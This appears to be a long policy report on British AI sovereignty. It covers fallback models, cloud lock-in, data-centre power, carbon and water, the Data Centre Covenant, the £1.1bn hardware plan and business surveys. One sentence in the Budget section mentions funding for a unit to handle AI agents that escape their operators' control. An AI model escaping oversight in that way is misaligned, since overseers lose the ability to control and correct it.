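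Sending a request to a different model is easier than getting an equally good answer from it. Instructions that work well with one model may produce longer, vaguer or wrongly formatted answers from another. The firm should keep a few hundred real tasks with known good answers, run them through each fallback model, and repeat the test whenever a model changes.

A small difference in accuracy between models can create a lot of extra work. If a model sorts 1,000 customer emails a day and gets 98% right, staff have 20 mistakes to correct each day. With a fallback model that gets 94% right, they have 60. The firm may accept that for three weeks, but it should know beforehand who will do the extra work.

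Agents need more testing because they take many steps and use other software. An agent that processes refunds might look up an order, check the policy and make a payment. A replacement that gets one step wrong could pay the wrong customer, so the firm should test it with simulated payments first and perhaps have a person approve payments after the switch.

Legal checks can take as long as technical ones. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to review data rules, industry regulations and their promises to customers before sending work to another model. A law firm that has promised clients that it will use only one approved AI supplier cannot send their documents to another at short notice.

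### Running a model at home

A firm is best protected against a foreign order when it runs an open-weight model on hardware it controls, because the developer cannot switch the model off. The firm would lose part of that protection if it ran the model in an American company's London data centre, since that company could still close the firm's account.

The best open-weight models are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes even before it runs. Running it therefore requires a server with several specialised chips, which would probably cost a few hundred thousand pounds, and someone to maintain the server. A smaller model may run on a single chip and be good enough to sort emails or search company documents.

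The difference in ability between open-weight and commercial models is smaller than many directors may assume. In June, Axios described Chinese open-weight models as rivals to Claude Opus 4.8, the model that Anthropic's customers fell back on. By December, the best open-weight models were still some months behind the best commercial ones. That gap may hardly show in contract summaries, but it matters more for long coding tasks, where a better model can finish work that a weaker one leaves incomplete or gets wrong.

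Most firms would do better to run their own model only for a few essential jobs. A hospital might use one to transcribe consultations but let its software developers rely on a commercial model, accepting that their work would be disrupted if it became unavailable.

A British alternative may also become available. The start-up Cosine is training a coding model, Lumen Sovereign, which it aimed to deliver in late 2026, according to the University of Bristol. BT, Lloyds and NatWest are among the institutions helping to shape it. If the model works well, a bank could use it as a fallback that doesn't depend on an American or Chinese developer, though it would still want to know who could withdraw the licence.

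### The case against spreading suppliers

Using two clouds costs more than using one. Suppose the firm with the £500,000 bill gets a 10% discount for keeping everything with AWS. If it splits the work between two clouds and loses the discount, it pays roughly £50,000 more. It may also need another engineer at £100,000 a year, which would bring the extra cost to about 30% of the original bill. The same money could instead pay for much better backups on one cloud.

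A second cloud can also make security worse. AWS and Azure control access to files differently, and a team that understands one may leave something exposed in the other. A company is probably safer with three engineers who know AWS thoroughly than with the same three dividing their time between both clouds. The CMA accepted that managing software across several clouds is technically complex and wanted AWS and Microsoft to do more to simplify it.

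A second cloud also doesn't automatically protect a firm from an outage. If the website runs on AWS and the customer database on Azure, a failure at either company stops the business. To keep running, the firm needs a complete working copy of its systems on each cloud and has to keep the two databases in sync. A bank may need that, but a furniture retailer can usually tolerate a few hours offline.

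Spreading AI work across suppliers is cheaper than spreading cloud work, because a firm can send a request to another model without moving its whole database. But each additional supplier may receive confidential data, and each has its own contract and is subject to its own government. A firm worried about foreign legal orders could increase its exposure by sending the same client files to four companies.

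For most small and medium-sized firms, the sensible choice is one main cloud, an encrypted backup somewhere else and a tested second AI model. They can keep the cost of leaving down by using standard databases where these work nearly as well as the provider's own, and by avoiding spending commitments that last longer than their plans. Moving one small system to another provider as a trial is also worthwhile. If the engineers expect it to take a week and it takes two months, the firm will know to start planning well before its contract ends.

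## Electricity, water and carbon for data centres in Britain

A firm that moves its AI work from a foreign data centre to a British one also moves the electricity demand and water use to Britain. Whether total emissions rise or fall depends mainly on the grid that supplied the old data centre. British electricity is much cleaner than Poland's but dirtier than France's, and in 2023 it cost data centres about four times as much as American power. Connecting a new site to the grid can also take years.

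### Who raised energy in August 2026

Suppliers promoting sovereignty in August seem to have said little about its environmental impact. Damore's summary of BT's argument, for example, covers security, data location and dependence on suppliers, but not power or carbon.

After the Green Party called for "brakes" on new data centres, Rosa Curling of Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns against the power of big technology companies, warned that one hyperscale site could need a gigawatt (GW) of power and cause millions of tonnes of climate pollution. *Foxglove comment on UK Green Party’s call to “put the brakes”* (Hegarty, 2026) also quotes the government's reply that developers "must plan to use clean power".

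Business commentators worried more about supply and cost. Rosa & Roubini's *UK Data Centers* (2026), a consultancy paper from the same month, named electricity supply, grid capacity and energy prices as the main limits on growth. Matthew Baynes of Schneider Electric had made a similar case on 29 July and wanted the government to move energy levies from electricity bills to general taxation. His company sells power and cooling systems for data centres, so it would gain if more were built. The environmental debate picked up at the end of October, when ministers published voluntary standards for data centres.

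### How much electricity they use

The most reliable figures come from electricity meters. Shah (2026), in *Data centre electricity consumption in Great Britain, 2020 – 2024*, matched meters to 242 data centres for the energy department. These centres used 4.5 terawatt-hours (TWh) from the grid in 2024, 41% more than in 2020 and 2% of the 2024 total. The count leaves out data centres that companies run for their own use.

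*Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing of 23 November (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), puts the share higher, at around 2.5%. The briefing's online summary, also titled *Data centres* (Hewitt, 2026), links that figure to a House of Lords debate in January 2025, so it is older than the metered one. City AM's *Britain’s data centres are eating the grid* gives 6%.

Some of the confusion probably comes from mixing up capacity and use. Britain's data centres have a capacity of about 2 GW, which is the most power they can draw. Spence (2026), in *What's the problem with data centres?*, wrote that they "use" about 2 GW, but 4.5 TWh over a year averages only about 0.5 GW. For City AM's 6% to be right, the sites would have to run at roughly 85% of capacity all year, but meter readings suggest they run at about a quarter of capacity.

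Data centres' electricity demand is also geographically concentrated. London and the South East account for 77% of it, and data centres use 65% of the grid electricity consumed in Slough.

Forecasts are much less certain. Clark and colleagues expect data centres' consumption to rise fourfold by 2030, which would be 18 TWh a year if it started from the metered figure. Energy UK's *Response to Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres* (2026) said data centres could use 12% of Britain's electricity by 2050. The government wants 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030. Running at 70% of capacity, which is plausible for expensive AI chips, those data centres alone would use about 37 TWh a year, about twice that 18 TWh. Either Clark and colleagues' forecast is too low or much of the 6 GW will be built after 2030.

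### Why British power costs more

*Power Planning and Policy Are Where Britain's AI Future Will Be Won* (Baynes, 2026) reports that British industrial electricity prices are 63% above the median for members of the International Energy Agency. It cites an estimate by the trade body techUK that powering a 100-megawatt (MW) site cost £226.5m in Britain in 2023, against £56.8m in the United States. For a site running at full power all year, that is about 26p a kilowatt-hour in Britain and 6.5p in the United States.

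British prices were still unusually high in 2023, after the energy crisis, so the gap may have narrowed since. The Commons Library briefing also says British power is four times as expensive as American power, citing the Social Market Foundation, a think tank. But this ratio is so close to techUK's that both figures may come from the same source.

The price of a cloud service includes the cost of electricity, so customers don't see it separately. This cost matters most for AI, which uses far more electricity than file storage. A British provider that pays four times as much for power has to charge more, accept a lower profit or find a cheaper site.

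### The queue for the grid

Developers have asked for far more power than they are likely to use. Spence, citing the Guardian, reported that 315 data centres were seeking 73 GW of connections, while Britain's peak demand is about 45 GW. Ofgem, the energy regulator, had earlier counted 140 data centres seeking 50 GW, according to Global Government Forum's *Data centres threaten UK’s ability to meet climate targets, fear MPs*.

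The wider queue for new demand, which includes factories and other large users, grew even faster. It rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025), an update from the law firm CMS.

Most of the 73 GW will probably never be built, because a developer can apply for power at several places and build at one, or apply in the hope of selling the site. Alexander (2026), in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom*, found nearly 20 GW of planned or announced projects, of which only 5.3 GW came from companies already running data centres. The 73 GW is therefore a poor forecast of demand, but it still holds up serious projects, which have to wait behind speculative ones. Baynes put the delays at up to eight years.

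AI Growth Zones are the government's main response to limited grid capacity. There are five, each able to support more than 500 MW of data centres, and sites in them get faster connections and lower energy bills. Electric Insights' *AI and data centres push up Britain's electricity demand* describes them as areas with good grid connections and power stations that can supply clean electricity steadily. The zones should move some growth away from Slough, but giving one site priority doesn't add capacity, so another project may have to wait longer until the grid is expanded.

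### A 10-megawatt site in three countries

A data centre whose servers can draw up to 10 MW would be bigger than 93 of the 154 British sites in Alexander's dataset, but small compared with those developers are planning. If its servers run at 70% of their maximum on average, they draw an average of 7 MW. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is about 61,000 megawatt-hours (MWh).

The building also needs electricity for cooling and lighting. Engineers measure this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity divided by the amount that reaches the computers. At a PUE of 1.3, the site uses about 80,000 MWh a year, roughly as much as 30,000 British homes. Its emissions depend on carbon intensity, the carbon released per unit of electricity. The intensities in the table are rounded assumptions, close to recent national averages.

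| Country | Carbon per kilowatt-hour | Emissions in a year |
|---|---|---|
| France | 25g | 2,000 tonnes |
| Britain | 125g | 10,000 tonnes |
| Poland | 600g | 48,000 tonnes |

France's figure is low because it gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, while Poland still burns a lot of coal. The choice of country affects emissions far more than the efficiency of the building. Improving the British site's PUE from 1.5 to 1.3 would save about 1,500 tonnes a year, but running the same servers in France would save 8,000.

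The 70% assumption is high for existing sites. The average British data centre seems to draw only a quarter of its capacity, and if this site did the same, its emissions would be a little over a third of those in the table.

The table also leaves out the carbon emitted in making the servers and constructing the building. WorldGBC, an international network of green building councils, attributes 20–30% of a typical data centre's lifetime emissions to these two sources. The share would be much larger in France, where running the site emits so little carbon.

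At the British grid's carbon intensity, data centres' electricity use produced an estimated 560,000 tonnes of emissions in 2024, or around 0.15% of the national total. Curling's one-gigawatt site would add about 1.1 million tonnes a year at full power on the current grid. It would take a couple of years to emit the "millions" of tonnes she refers to, or less if it burned gas.

Growth is therefore a bigger worry than the present level. Global Government Forum reported that the energy department told the BBC its modelling includes data centres' emissions. But City AM reported that the government has raised its forecast for those emissions 100-fold, which leaves some doubt about how useful the earlier modelling was.

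### Renewable certificates and the power a site draws

A provider can advertise a British site as 100% renewable even when a gas power station is supplying it. Renewable generators receive a certificate for each megawatt-hour they produce and can sell it separately from the electricity. The 10 MW site could buy 80,000 certificates to match its annual use on paper. Many of those certificates might come from sunny afternoons or windy nights, while the site draws about 9 MW around the clock, including on still January evenings.

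Hour-by-hour matching is stricter because the provider counts clean electricity only if a generator on the same grid produced it in the hour when the site used it. Suppose the site contracts with a wind farm that produces 80,000 MWh a year. On a windy night the farm may produce 25 MW, but the site can count only the 9 MW it uses. If the wind covers 65% of the site's needs, the other 28,000 MWh come from the general grid and cause about 3,500 tonnes of emissions, whereas with annual certificates the provider could report none.

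Because of this mismatch, CETEx's *Submission to the UK Government consultation* considered a short-term rise in data centre emissions largely unavoidable. Batteries help for a few hours, but a week with little wind requires another source, such as nuclear power or gas.

The effect on emissions also depends on whether the money leads to new generation. Large operators often sign power purchase agreements, long-term contracts to buy a project's electricity. Such a contract adds clean power to the grid if it secures bank funding for a new wind farm, but if the wind farm has been running for ten years, it may only change who can claim the power. Clark and colleagues note doubts in some studies about whether these agreements cut emissions. A customer comparing suppliers should ask how much of a site's electricity use they match with clean power each hour, and how much of that power comes from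 generators built because of the contract.

### Water

Data centres use water mostly for cooling. In evaporative systems, some of the water turns to vapour and carries heat away, which saves electricity but needs a constant supply of water. A closed-loop system recirculates the same liquid, so it loses very little, but it has to remove the heat with fans or refrigeration, which can use more electricity.

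WorldGBC says a large data centre can use up to 20 million litres of water a day, which it compares to the use of a town of 10,000 to 50,000 people. In Britain, that much water would supply about 140,000 people at home, so the comparison understates the demand. A site that used this much would be a serious burden in the dry South East, where many data centres are, although one with closed-loop cooling could use a tiny fraction of the amount.

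Cloud customers can ask how much water the site running their work uses each year, though they can't choose its cooling system. A company-wide average isn't much help, because water is scarcer in Slough than in the west of Scotland.

### The Data Centre Covenant

Ministers published their standards for data centres on 28 October, the day of John Healey's Budget. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) contains five tests, covering energy bills, local communities, the environment, jobs and security.

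Ministers want new sites to have a PUE of 1.3 or better, take as little as possible from public water supplies, and reuse waste heat where there is a nearby user. They want "strategic" data centres to report their energy, water and emissions every year, and developers to pay for the energy costs they create and support investment in clean power. Developers may struggle to meet both the efficiency and water standards, because closed-loop cooling can raise electricity use.

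On security, data centres should provide reliable computing for the NHS and other public services, work with the National Cyber Security Centre and join government exercises on prioritising essential services, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026). An American hyperscaler could presumably meet these requests, since they concern access and cooperation rather than ownership.

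None of this is binding on an ordinary data centre. Ministers "encourage" every developer to meet the tests but require it only of those seeking government help for strategic sites, and they haven't yet defined "strategic". Bot Mutiny found no penalty for failing the tests. A developer that ignores the covenant loses only the chance of government help, though it must still follow existing planning, water and pollution rules.

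That help could be very valuable to a large project, though. Ministers plan to reserve grid connections for strategic sites and move existing connection contracts to those sites. The government describes this as faster and more certain delivery "in return for responsible development" (Woollacott, 2026, *Data Centre Covenant*). A developer whose site could open in 2029 instead of 2034 would probably agree to publish some water figures.

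The most awkward part of the offer is that "exceptionally strategic" projects may be allowed to generate their own electricity on site, for example with gas turbines, while they wait for a grid connection. BusinessGreen's *British Datacentre Covenant* (2026) reported fears that this would increase fossil fuel use. Developers could already use gas, and *The energy nexus* (2026), a guide by the law firm BCLP, listed turbines, engines and fuel cells among the ways to do so.

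On gas, which emits about 450g of carbon per kilowatt-hour, the 10 MW site would emit around 36,000 tonnes a year, more than three times as much as on the British grid. So the sites that ministers consider most important to the country could be among its dirtiest for several years. The government promised tight controls and said it would allow gas power only where it could not find grid capacity in time.

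*The Data Centre Covenant's missing piece* (Langford, 2026) made a different criticism in December, arguing that the covenant would work only if suppliers, developers and operators planned for growth together. Langford works for SmartestEnergy, an energy supplier that would benefit from a place in those discussions. The point is still reasonable, because a developer can build a data centre faster than anyone can build the wind farms and power lines to supply it.

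### When a British site is the greener choice

Moving work to a British data centre usually cuts emissions if the old site was on a dirtier grid. It can also cut them for a firm that runs servers in an old office. If the office server room has a PUE of 2, moving the same work to a British data centre with a PUE of 1.3 would cut electricity use by 35%, even if the firm kept its old machines.

Moving work from France to Britain will normally raise emissions. A firm that wants British jurisdiction for its client files may accept that, but it could still run less sensitive jobs abroad, such as training a model on public data, which doesn't have to happen near the customers.

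For most firms, the emissions from cloud servers are small. Servers that draw 10 kilowatts around the clock would cause about 14 tonnes of emissions a year in Britain and 3 in France. The difference is roughly what six petrol cars emit in a year, so it shouldn't outweigh a serious legal or security concern.

National average emissions figures can mislead when a site adds new demand. British wind farms don't produce more when a data centre opens in Slough, so a gas plant often supplies the extra electricity. The extra emissions could then be about three times what the average implies, until someone builds more clean generation. France has a milder version of the problem, because electricity used there can't be exported to replace gas or coal power in neighbouring countries.

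On very windy nights, parts of Scotland sometimes generate more electricity than the power lines can carry south, so the grid operator pays wind farms to produce less. A data centre nearby could use the surplus with almost no extra carbon, though it would need another source when the wind dropped.

Running on clean Scottish electricity wouldn't make such a site sovereign if an American company controlled its computers. Alexander reports that CoreWeave, an American company, is the only announced tenant of the large data centre in the North Lanarkshire growth zone, and that American technology firms dominate the projects planned across Britain.

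More efficient chips could serve both aims, and they are the part of the hardware plan most relevant to energy. Some of the British companies with contracts under the plan are trying to cut the power that AI systems need. If a new chip halved the electricity needed for each task and the amount of work stayed the same, the 10 MW site's British emissions would fall from 10,000 tonnes to 5,000.

Chips that use half the electricity would halve the emissions from each answer, but they probably wouldn't change a data centre's total much. An operator that has waited years for a 10 MW connection will want to use all of it, so it is more likely to install twice as many chips and sell twice as many answers. Imperial College London's *Evidence submission to the inquiry into risks and opportunities* lists better hardware alongside efficient buildings and cleaner electricity, and warns that the difficulty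 is introducing them fast enough to keep up with demand. British chips are unlikely to help much before 2030.

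## Whether £1.1bn is enough

The £1.1bn is a lot of money for a handful of British chip start-ups, and it should give researchers a much bigger supercomputer. It would cover only a small part of the cost of a British rival to Amazon's cloud, which ministers never offered to build. Most critics who call the sum too small have a far broader programme in mind, and many of them sell the products and services that programme would need.

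### Few complaints before the autumn

No prominent supplier seems to have complained in August that the plan was too small. BT Wholesale's Gavin Jones treated the plan as proof that sovereignty mattered, and the chip and quantum specialists ITPro quoted in June had welcomed it.

When the government launched its £500m Sovereign AI Fund in April, some suppliers had the opposite worry, that Britain would try to do too much by itself. George Tziahanas of the data company Archive360 warned against building a fully domestic supply chain because the United States and China were so far ahead. Tarek Nseir of the consultancy Valliance said relying on American technology was "far from a bad thing" and wanted more help for companies to use it. Only about one in six British businesses had adopted AI in their core operations, according to IT Brief UK's *UK launches GBP £500m sovereign AI fund amid doubts*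 (2026).

Both men work with companies that use other people's AI, so they had reason to prefer spending on adoption. But a small manufacturer that hasn't yet found a use for AI will get more from practical help than from a new British chip.

### The request for £20bn

By late September the complaint was about money. On 28 September, Koopman (2026) reported in *'Resilience or reliance'* that technology executives had written to Andy Burnham and his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. They wanted a "Sovereign AI Capability Plan" within 90 days and a ten-year strategy with cross-party support, so that companies could invest without fearing that the next government would change course.

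UK tech executives also wanted at least £20bn over five years for computing, electricity, data centres and networks (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). Their other requests included money for British AI models, changes to planning and energy policy, and a faster way for government to buy sovereign AI.

The £20bn the executives proposed would be a mixture of public investment, procurement guarantees and co-investment by the state and private investors, so not all of it would be government spending. A guarantee to rent £1bn of computing from a new data centre, for example, would help the developer borrow without adding much to public spending if the government needed that computing anyway. The cost to taxpayers could therefore be well below £4bn a year, but nobody can say how far below without knowing the mixture.

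Many of the signatories could expect to receive some of the money. The start-up Cosine, which coordinated the letter, is developing the Lumen Sovereign coding model and could benefit directly from more public money for British models. The model already has backing from the government's Sovereign AI programme, according to Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026), and the company uses Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol. BT, Leonardo and Telefónica Tech, which also signed the letter, are Cosine's partners on the model.

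BT is also building data centres with Nscale, and the two companies, with Nvidia, helped found an industry forum on sovereign AI, Capacity reported. HPE, an American computer maker, built Isambard-AI and could bid to build similar machines. PA Consulting, Kainos and Sopra Steria advise public bodies or run their IT, so they could earn fees from a larger programme.

At least four of the eight signatories that Woollacott named have foreign parent companies: HPE (US), Leonardo (Italy), Telefónica Tech (Spain) and Sopra Steria (France). They could all do useful work in Britain, but a £20bn programme that paid them would leave Britain relying on foreign companies for part of its sovereign AI.

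The signatories' figure is a poor guide to how much the government needs to spend, because they have a financial interest in the money. They could still be right, and some of them know from experience what a data centre costs.

### UKAI's complaint about strategy

UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 AI businesses, made its own demand for "substantial funding" for a national strategy two days before the October Budget (Koopman, 2026, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*). Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, warned that Britain could become a "vassal state" that depends on the countries controlling its AI infrastructure. Narayan had heard a similar warning a week earlier (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*).

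Flagg was more interested in how the programmes fit together than in the size of each. He welcomed the hardware plan and the Sovereign AI Fund but said "nothing joins them together". That is a little unfair to the hardware plan, which connects research grants, testing, public purchases and investment for chip companies. The criticism applies better to AI policy as a whole, because the government has no comparable plan for British AI models or for the cloud services that businesses use.

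UKAI pointed to a recent Google Cloud outage that affected banks, businesses and courts. The outage is a good reason for a court to have a backup with another provider, but a weaker reason to fund a British provider, since British data centres fail too.

Charlotte Wilson of the cybersecurity company Check Point called piecemeal funding "tactical at best" and wanted the defence budget to include a strategy for AI in critical infrastructure (Woollacott, 2026, *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*). Putting the strategy in the defence budget might protect the money from later cuts, but it would also tend to favour military and security work over the needs of ordinary companies.

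### What the Budget added

John Healey, the chancellor, announced more than £700m for AI in his Budget on 28 October. He funded security generously but gave supporters of sovereign AI very little of what they had asked for.

*Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) lists £165m for biosecurity, £120m for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and £70m for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. It also lists £60m for AI cyber defences, £40m for a unit to deal with AI agents that escape their operators' control, and £24m for cybersecurity in public services. These total about £480m, roughly two-thirds of the package.

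Healey added £60m to the Sovereign AI Fund, raising it from £500m to £560m. He also promised new chip design capability in Edinburgh and an AI centre in Manchester, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200m in credits for using their models. The two American companies' credits could be worth more than three times what Healey added to the fund for British companies.

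Healey would have struggled to find £4bn a year. The government's rules require tax revenue to cover day-to-day spending, and its forecasts met that rule by only £15bn in 2029–30. An extra £4bn would have used up more than a quarter of that margin if it were all day-to-day spending. If it were all investment, it would have used up a sixth of the £24bn margin under a separate debt rule in the same year. Interest on government debt was already going to cost £14bn a year more than officials had expected in the spring, according to HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026).

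So £4bn a year was possible, but it would have competed with help for energy bills and many other demands. Any larger sum for AI is more likely to come in the next spending review or in the 10 Year Plan that Burnham and Healey have promised. The letter's 90 days end in late December, and as of early December the government did not appear to have published the capability plan.

A smaller programme has grown outside the Budget. In August ministers offered £100m in contracts for British AI companies working on public services. By December the scheme was worth £180m, according to *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (Wraight, 2026). Winning companies keep the intellectual property in what they develop, so they can sell it to private customers later.

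The first two contracts total only £5.1m, or about 3% of the budget. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million* (2026) reported that Arondite gets £3.1m for AI that can adapt to difficult conditions on the front line, while Doubleword gets £2m to make AI models cheaper to run on British infrastructure. Doubleword's work is more likely to help an ordinary business, because high running costs are one reason companies rent models from large American providers. A second round opened on 7 December.

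### How £1.1bn compares

The table shows each sum as a yearly rate. The rate for the hardware plan assumes that the government spends the money evenly from June 2026 to the end of 2030.

| Spending | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|
| AI Hardware Plan | £240m |
| Main public AI and computing programmes together | £600m |
| AWS data centres in Britain | £1.6bn |
| Open letter's request | £4bn |
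| Amazon's capital spending worldwide in 2026 | £165bn |

The letter's signatories asked for about 17 times the plan's yearly rate, but they also wanted power supplies, networks and AI models, whereas the plan is mainly about chips and one supercomputer. A fairer comparison includes the government's other programmes. In 2025 the government promised up to £2bn for computing, which probably includes the plan's supercomputer. Adding the plan's other £350m, the enlarged Sovereign AI Fund and the £180m procurement scheme gives about £3.1bn, or roughly £600m a year over five years. The signatories still asked for more than six times as much, and the gap may be wider if some of these budgets overlap.

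The plan's budget is very small compared with Amazon's capital spending. Verdict converted the £1.1bn to $1.47bn, and Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned about $220bn of capital spending this year. At that rate, Amazon spends the equivalent of the plan's budget in about two and a half days. The comparison is of limited use because Amazon's figure covers warehouses as well as data centres, and the company is building for customers all over the world.

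Amazon's spending in Britain is a better comparison. In 2024 AWS said it would spend £8bn on British data centres over five years, a yearly rate more than six times the hardware plan's. The government would need a much larger budget just to match one hyperscaler's spending in Britain.

Other governments' programmes are closer in size. In 2024 Canada, which has about 40% fewer people than Britain, set aside C$2bn over five years for AI computing, roughly the same amount as the hardware plan. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20bn fund for very large AI data centres. Scaled to Britain's population, that would be about £2.6bn, though the Commission expected much of the fund to come from private money. Both programmes may have changed since, and neither has quite the same purpose as the hardware plan.

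The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) called Britain's £2bn "modest" compared with other countries' commitments and concluded that Britain needed to focus. If ministers can't match the largest spenders, they are more likely to make a difference by funding a few kinds of chip than by spreading the money across many.

### What start-ups asked for

Another way to judge whether £1.1bn is enough is to look at demand from users. Start-ups apply to the Sovereign AI programme for free time on the AI Research Resource, measured in GPU hours. One GPU hour is an hour's use of a graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI work. In three months the programme received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026).

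A year has 8,760 hours, so meeting those requests would take about 7,600 chips running continuously for a year. Isambard-AI, the country's most powerful computer, has 5,400, according to NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*. It could supply at most about 47 million chip-hours a year. The start-ups therefore asked for 1.4 times its maximum annual supply, not counting any university use.

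Applicants probably asked for more computing than they need, because it is free to those who succeed. The average request was for about 335,000 hours, equal to running 38 chips for a year, but a few companies training large models may account for much of the total. Some chips can also do several times as much work in an hour as others.

The total also excludes large companies, which can't apply, and university researchers, who have their own routes, and it covers only three months of applications. In June, the programme doubled the computing time it offers start-ups. But that time comes from the same public pool that researchers use, so researchers may have to wait longer until more machines open.

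If commercial providers charged £2 a GPU hour, all 67 million hours start-ups requested would cost £134m, less than a fifth of the new supercomputer's budget and less than 1% of the £20bn. Even if start-ups requested that much every quarter, renting it all would cost about £540m a year. The requests support spending more on public computing, but nowhere near £4bn a year.

### Building chip companies

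The government's main defence is that it is trying to help chip companies and researchers, and that its early purchases will attract private investors. This defence is strongest for the chip companies, which could receive up to £670m of the plan through grants, chip purchases and the venture fund, although foreign firms may win some of it.

That is a substantial sum for the sector. The plan names five leading British companies, and an equal split would give each of them £134m. One of them, Fractile, raised £165m from investors in May 2026, so each share would be comparable to a large private funding round. It won't be enough if one of these companies has to mass-produce chips, but by then the company should have customers and lenders.

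There is still little evidence that public money draws in private money. Fractile raised its £165m from private investors before ministers published the plan. The Sovereign AI Fund and the British Business Bank invested in November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026), and the chip contract followed in December. The £100m purchase commitment that ministers had already announced may have encouraged the private investors, or they may simply have liked the company. A better test will be whether OLIX, Lumai and smaller firms find it easier to raise money in 2027.

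Beyond the £1.1bn, the UK government wants pension funds to invest in chip companies, and its export credit agency, UK Export Finance, can support loans to firms that sell abroad. But private money won't turn this plan into the £20bn programme the letter's signatories wanted, because each public pound would have to attract about £17 of private investment.

Ownership may be a bigger problem than the size of the budget. *Who owns the future?* (Darling, 2026) used freedom of information requests to show that American owners control over a third of the firms in which the government's main AI fund has invested. Arm, the British chip designer that ministers most like to mention, has belonged mainly to Japan's SoftBank since 2016. A successful chip company can still provide good jobs in Bristol under a foreign owner, but it would give ministers less bargaining power.

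### Supplying researchers

The £750m supercomputer should help researchers substantially, though it probably won't end the queue. If each chip costs £50,000, including its share of the building, cooling and network, the budget would buy 15,000 chips, nearly three times as many as Isambard-AI has. They could supply about 130 million chip-hours a year, twice what the start-ups requested in three months.

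Researchers may not be able to use all of those hours as they would like. More than half of the budget is for specialised chips, including £150m for chips designed to run trained models. These chips may not suit the software of a team that wants to train a new model. The full service also won't open until 2029–30, when researchers will probably want much more computing than they do now.

The machine will also be expensive to run. At two kilowatts a chip, 15,000 chips would draw 30 megawatts, which would cost nearly £70m a year at 2023 British electricity prices. If ministers don't fund this separately, the host laboratory may have to leave part of the machine idle.

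### A cloud for British companies

£1.1bn is far too little to give companies a British alternative to AWS or Microsoft. Nebius's pledge works out at about £26m per megawatt of AI capacity. At that price, the hardware plan's whole budget would buy 42 megawatts, less than 1% of the six gigawatts ministers want by 2030.

The letter's £20bn would buy about 770 megawatts of computing if all of it were spent on that. That would be a large amount, but the signatories wanted it for government, defence, universities and "strategic industry". A bank might qualify as strategic industry, but a furniture retailer probably wouldn't. The retailer would also need databases, security tools and support staff, which take years to develop and aren't provided by a data centre full of AI chips.

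Money also can't remove every obstacle quickly. A British cloud company with a large grant would still have to wait for a grid connection and pay British electricity prices, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) put at three times American levels. OpenAI had withdrawn from its Stargate UK data centre project by April, so even a well-funded company may decide to build elsewhere.

The government could do more for British cloud companies with money it already spends. Public bodies spend £1bn a year on cloud services. If they moved a quarter of that to British providers, those companies would gain about £250m a year, roughly as much as the whole plan spends annually. Public bodies would have to pay to switch and might get a worse service at first.

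## Whether organisations have changed what they buy

Public bodies haven't begun moving a quarter of their cloud spending to British providers, and few private companies seem to be leaving the American clouds either. Most British IT managers who answer surveys say they worry about depending on American technology, as they did well before the AI Hardware Plan, but only 15% in Civo's 2026 survey had successfully moved to a British alternative. The largest named contracts have gone to American companies.

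### Surveys before and after the plan

Most of the surveys come from companies that would gain if customers left the hyperscalers. OVHcloud's *Half of organisations now see data sovereignty as crucial* (2025) reports on large organisations. Civo's *83% of IT leaders concerned that geopolitical developments threaten control* followed a few months later. IT Brief UK's *UK IT leaders move away from US clouds over sovereignty fears* covers a June 2025 survey of IT managers by the research firm Vanson Bourne for Asanti, which rents out data centre space for customers' own servers. UKTN's *UK businesses are ‘worried’ about data being stored in the US* (2025) covers a survey of smaller firms by the hosting companies team.blue and names.co.uk.

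In early 2026 the German hosting company IONOS asked small firms about AI (*UK SMBs demand digital sovereignty as ‘trust deficit’ stalls AI adoption*, 2026). Red Hat, an American open-source software company, asked IT managers what they would do if their main AI provider cut them off. Civo then repeated its survey.

Two later polls appeared in TechRadar's *Half of UK businesses say AI fears mean they want more control* (2026) and Cawley's *'Digital sovereignty should be about choice, not walls'* (2026).

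| Date | Sponsor | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OVHcloud | 500 IT decision-makers, large organisations | Is data sovereignty crucial? | 51% yes |
| Spring 2025 | Civo | 1,006 IT leaders | Could geopolitics affect control of your data? | 83% worried |
| June 2025 | Asanti | 100 senior IT decision-makers | Are you taking steps to reduce exposure to US clouds? | 52% of public or hybrid cloud users |
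| September 2025 | team.blue, names.co.uk | Small and medium-sized firms | Are you worried about data stored in the US? | 73% yes |
| January–March 2026 | IONOS | 1,001 decision-makers, firms with up to 250 staff | Must your AI come from a trustworthy European vendor? | 27% yes |
| March 2026 | Red Hat | 100 UK IT decision-makers, of 500 in five countries | Do you have an exit strategy for your main AI provider? | 67% yes |
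| First half of 2026 | Civo | 1,000 IT leaders | Would you consider switching cloud provider? | 66% yes |
| September 2026 | Reported by TechRadar | UK businesses | Do fears about AI make you want more control of data? | Half |
| November 2026 | Reported by Cawley | British public | Is dependence on technology a national security issue? | Most say yes |

Ministers published the plan on 8 June 2026, so it cannot have affected the first six results. It probably didn't affect Civo's second survey either, because the company published it in June and needed time to analyse 1,000 answers. YouGov had finished the interviews for the IONOS survey by March, although IONOS didn't announce the results until 17 June.

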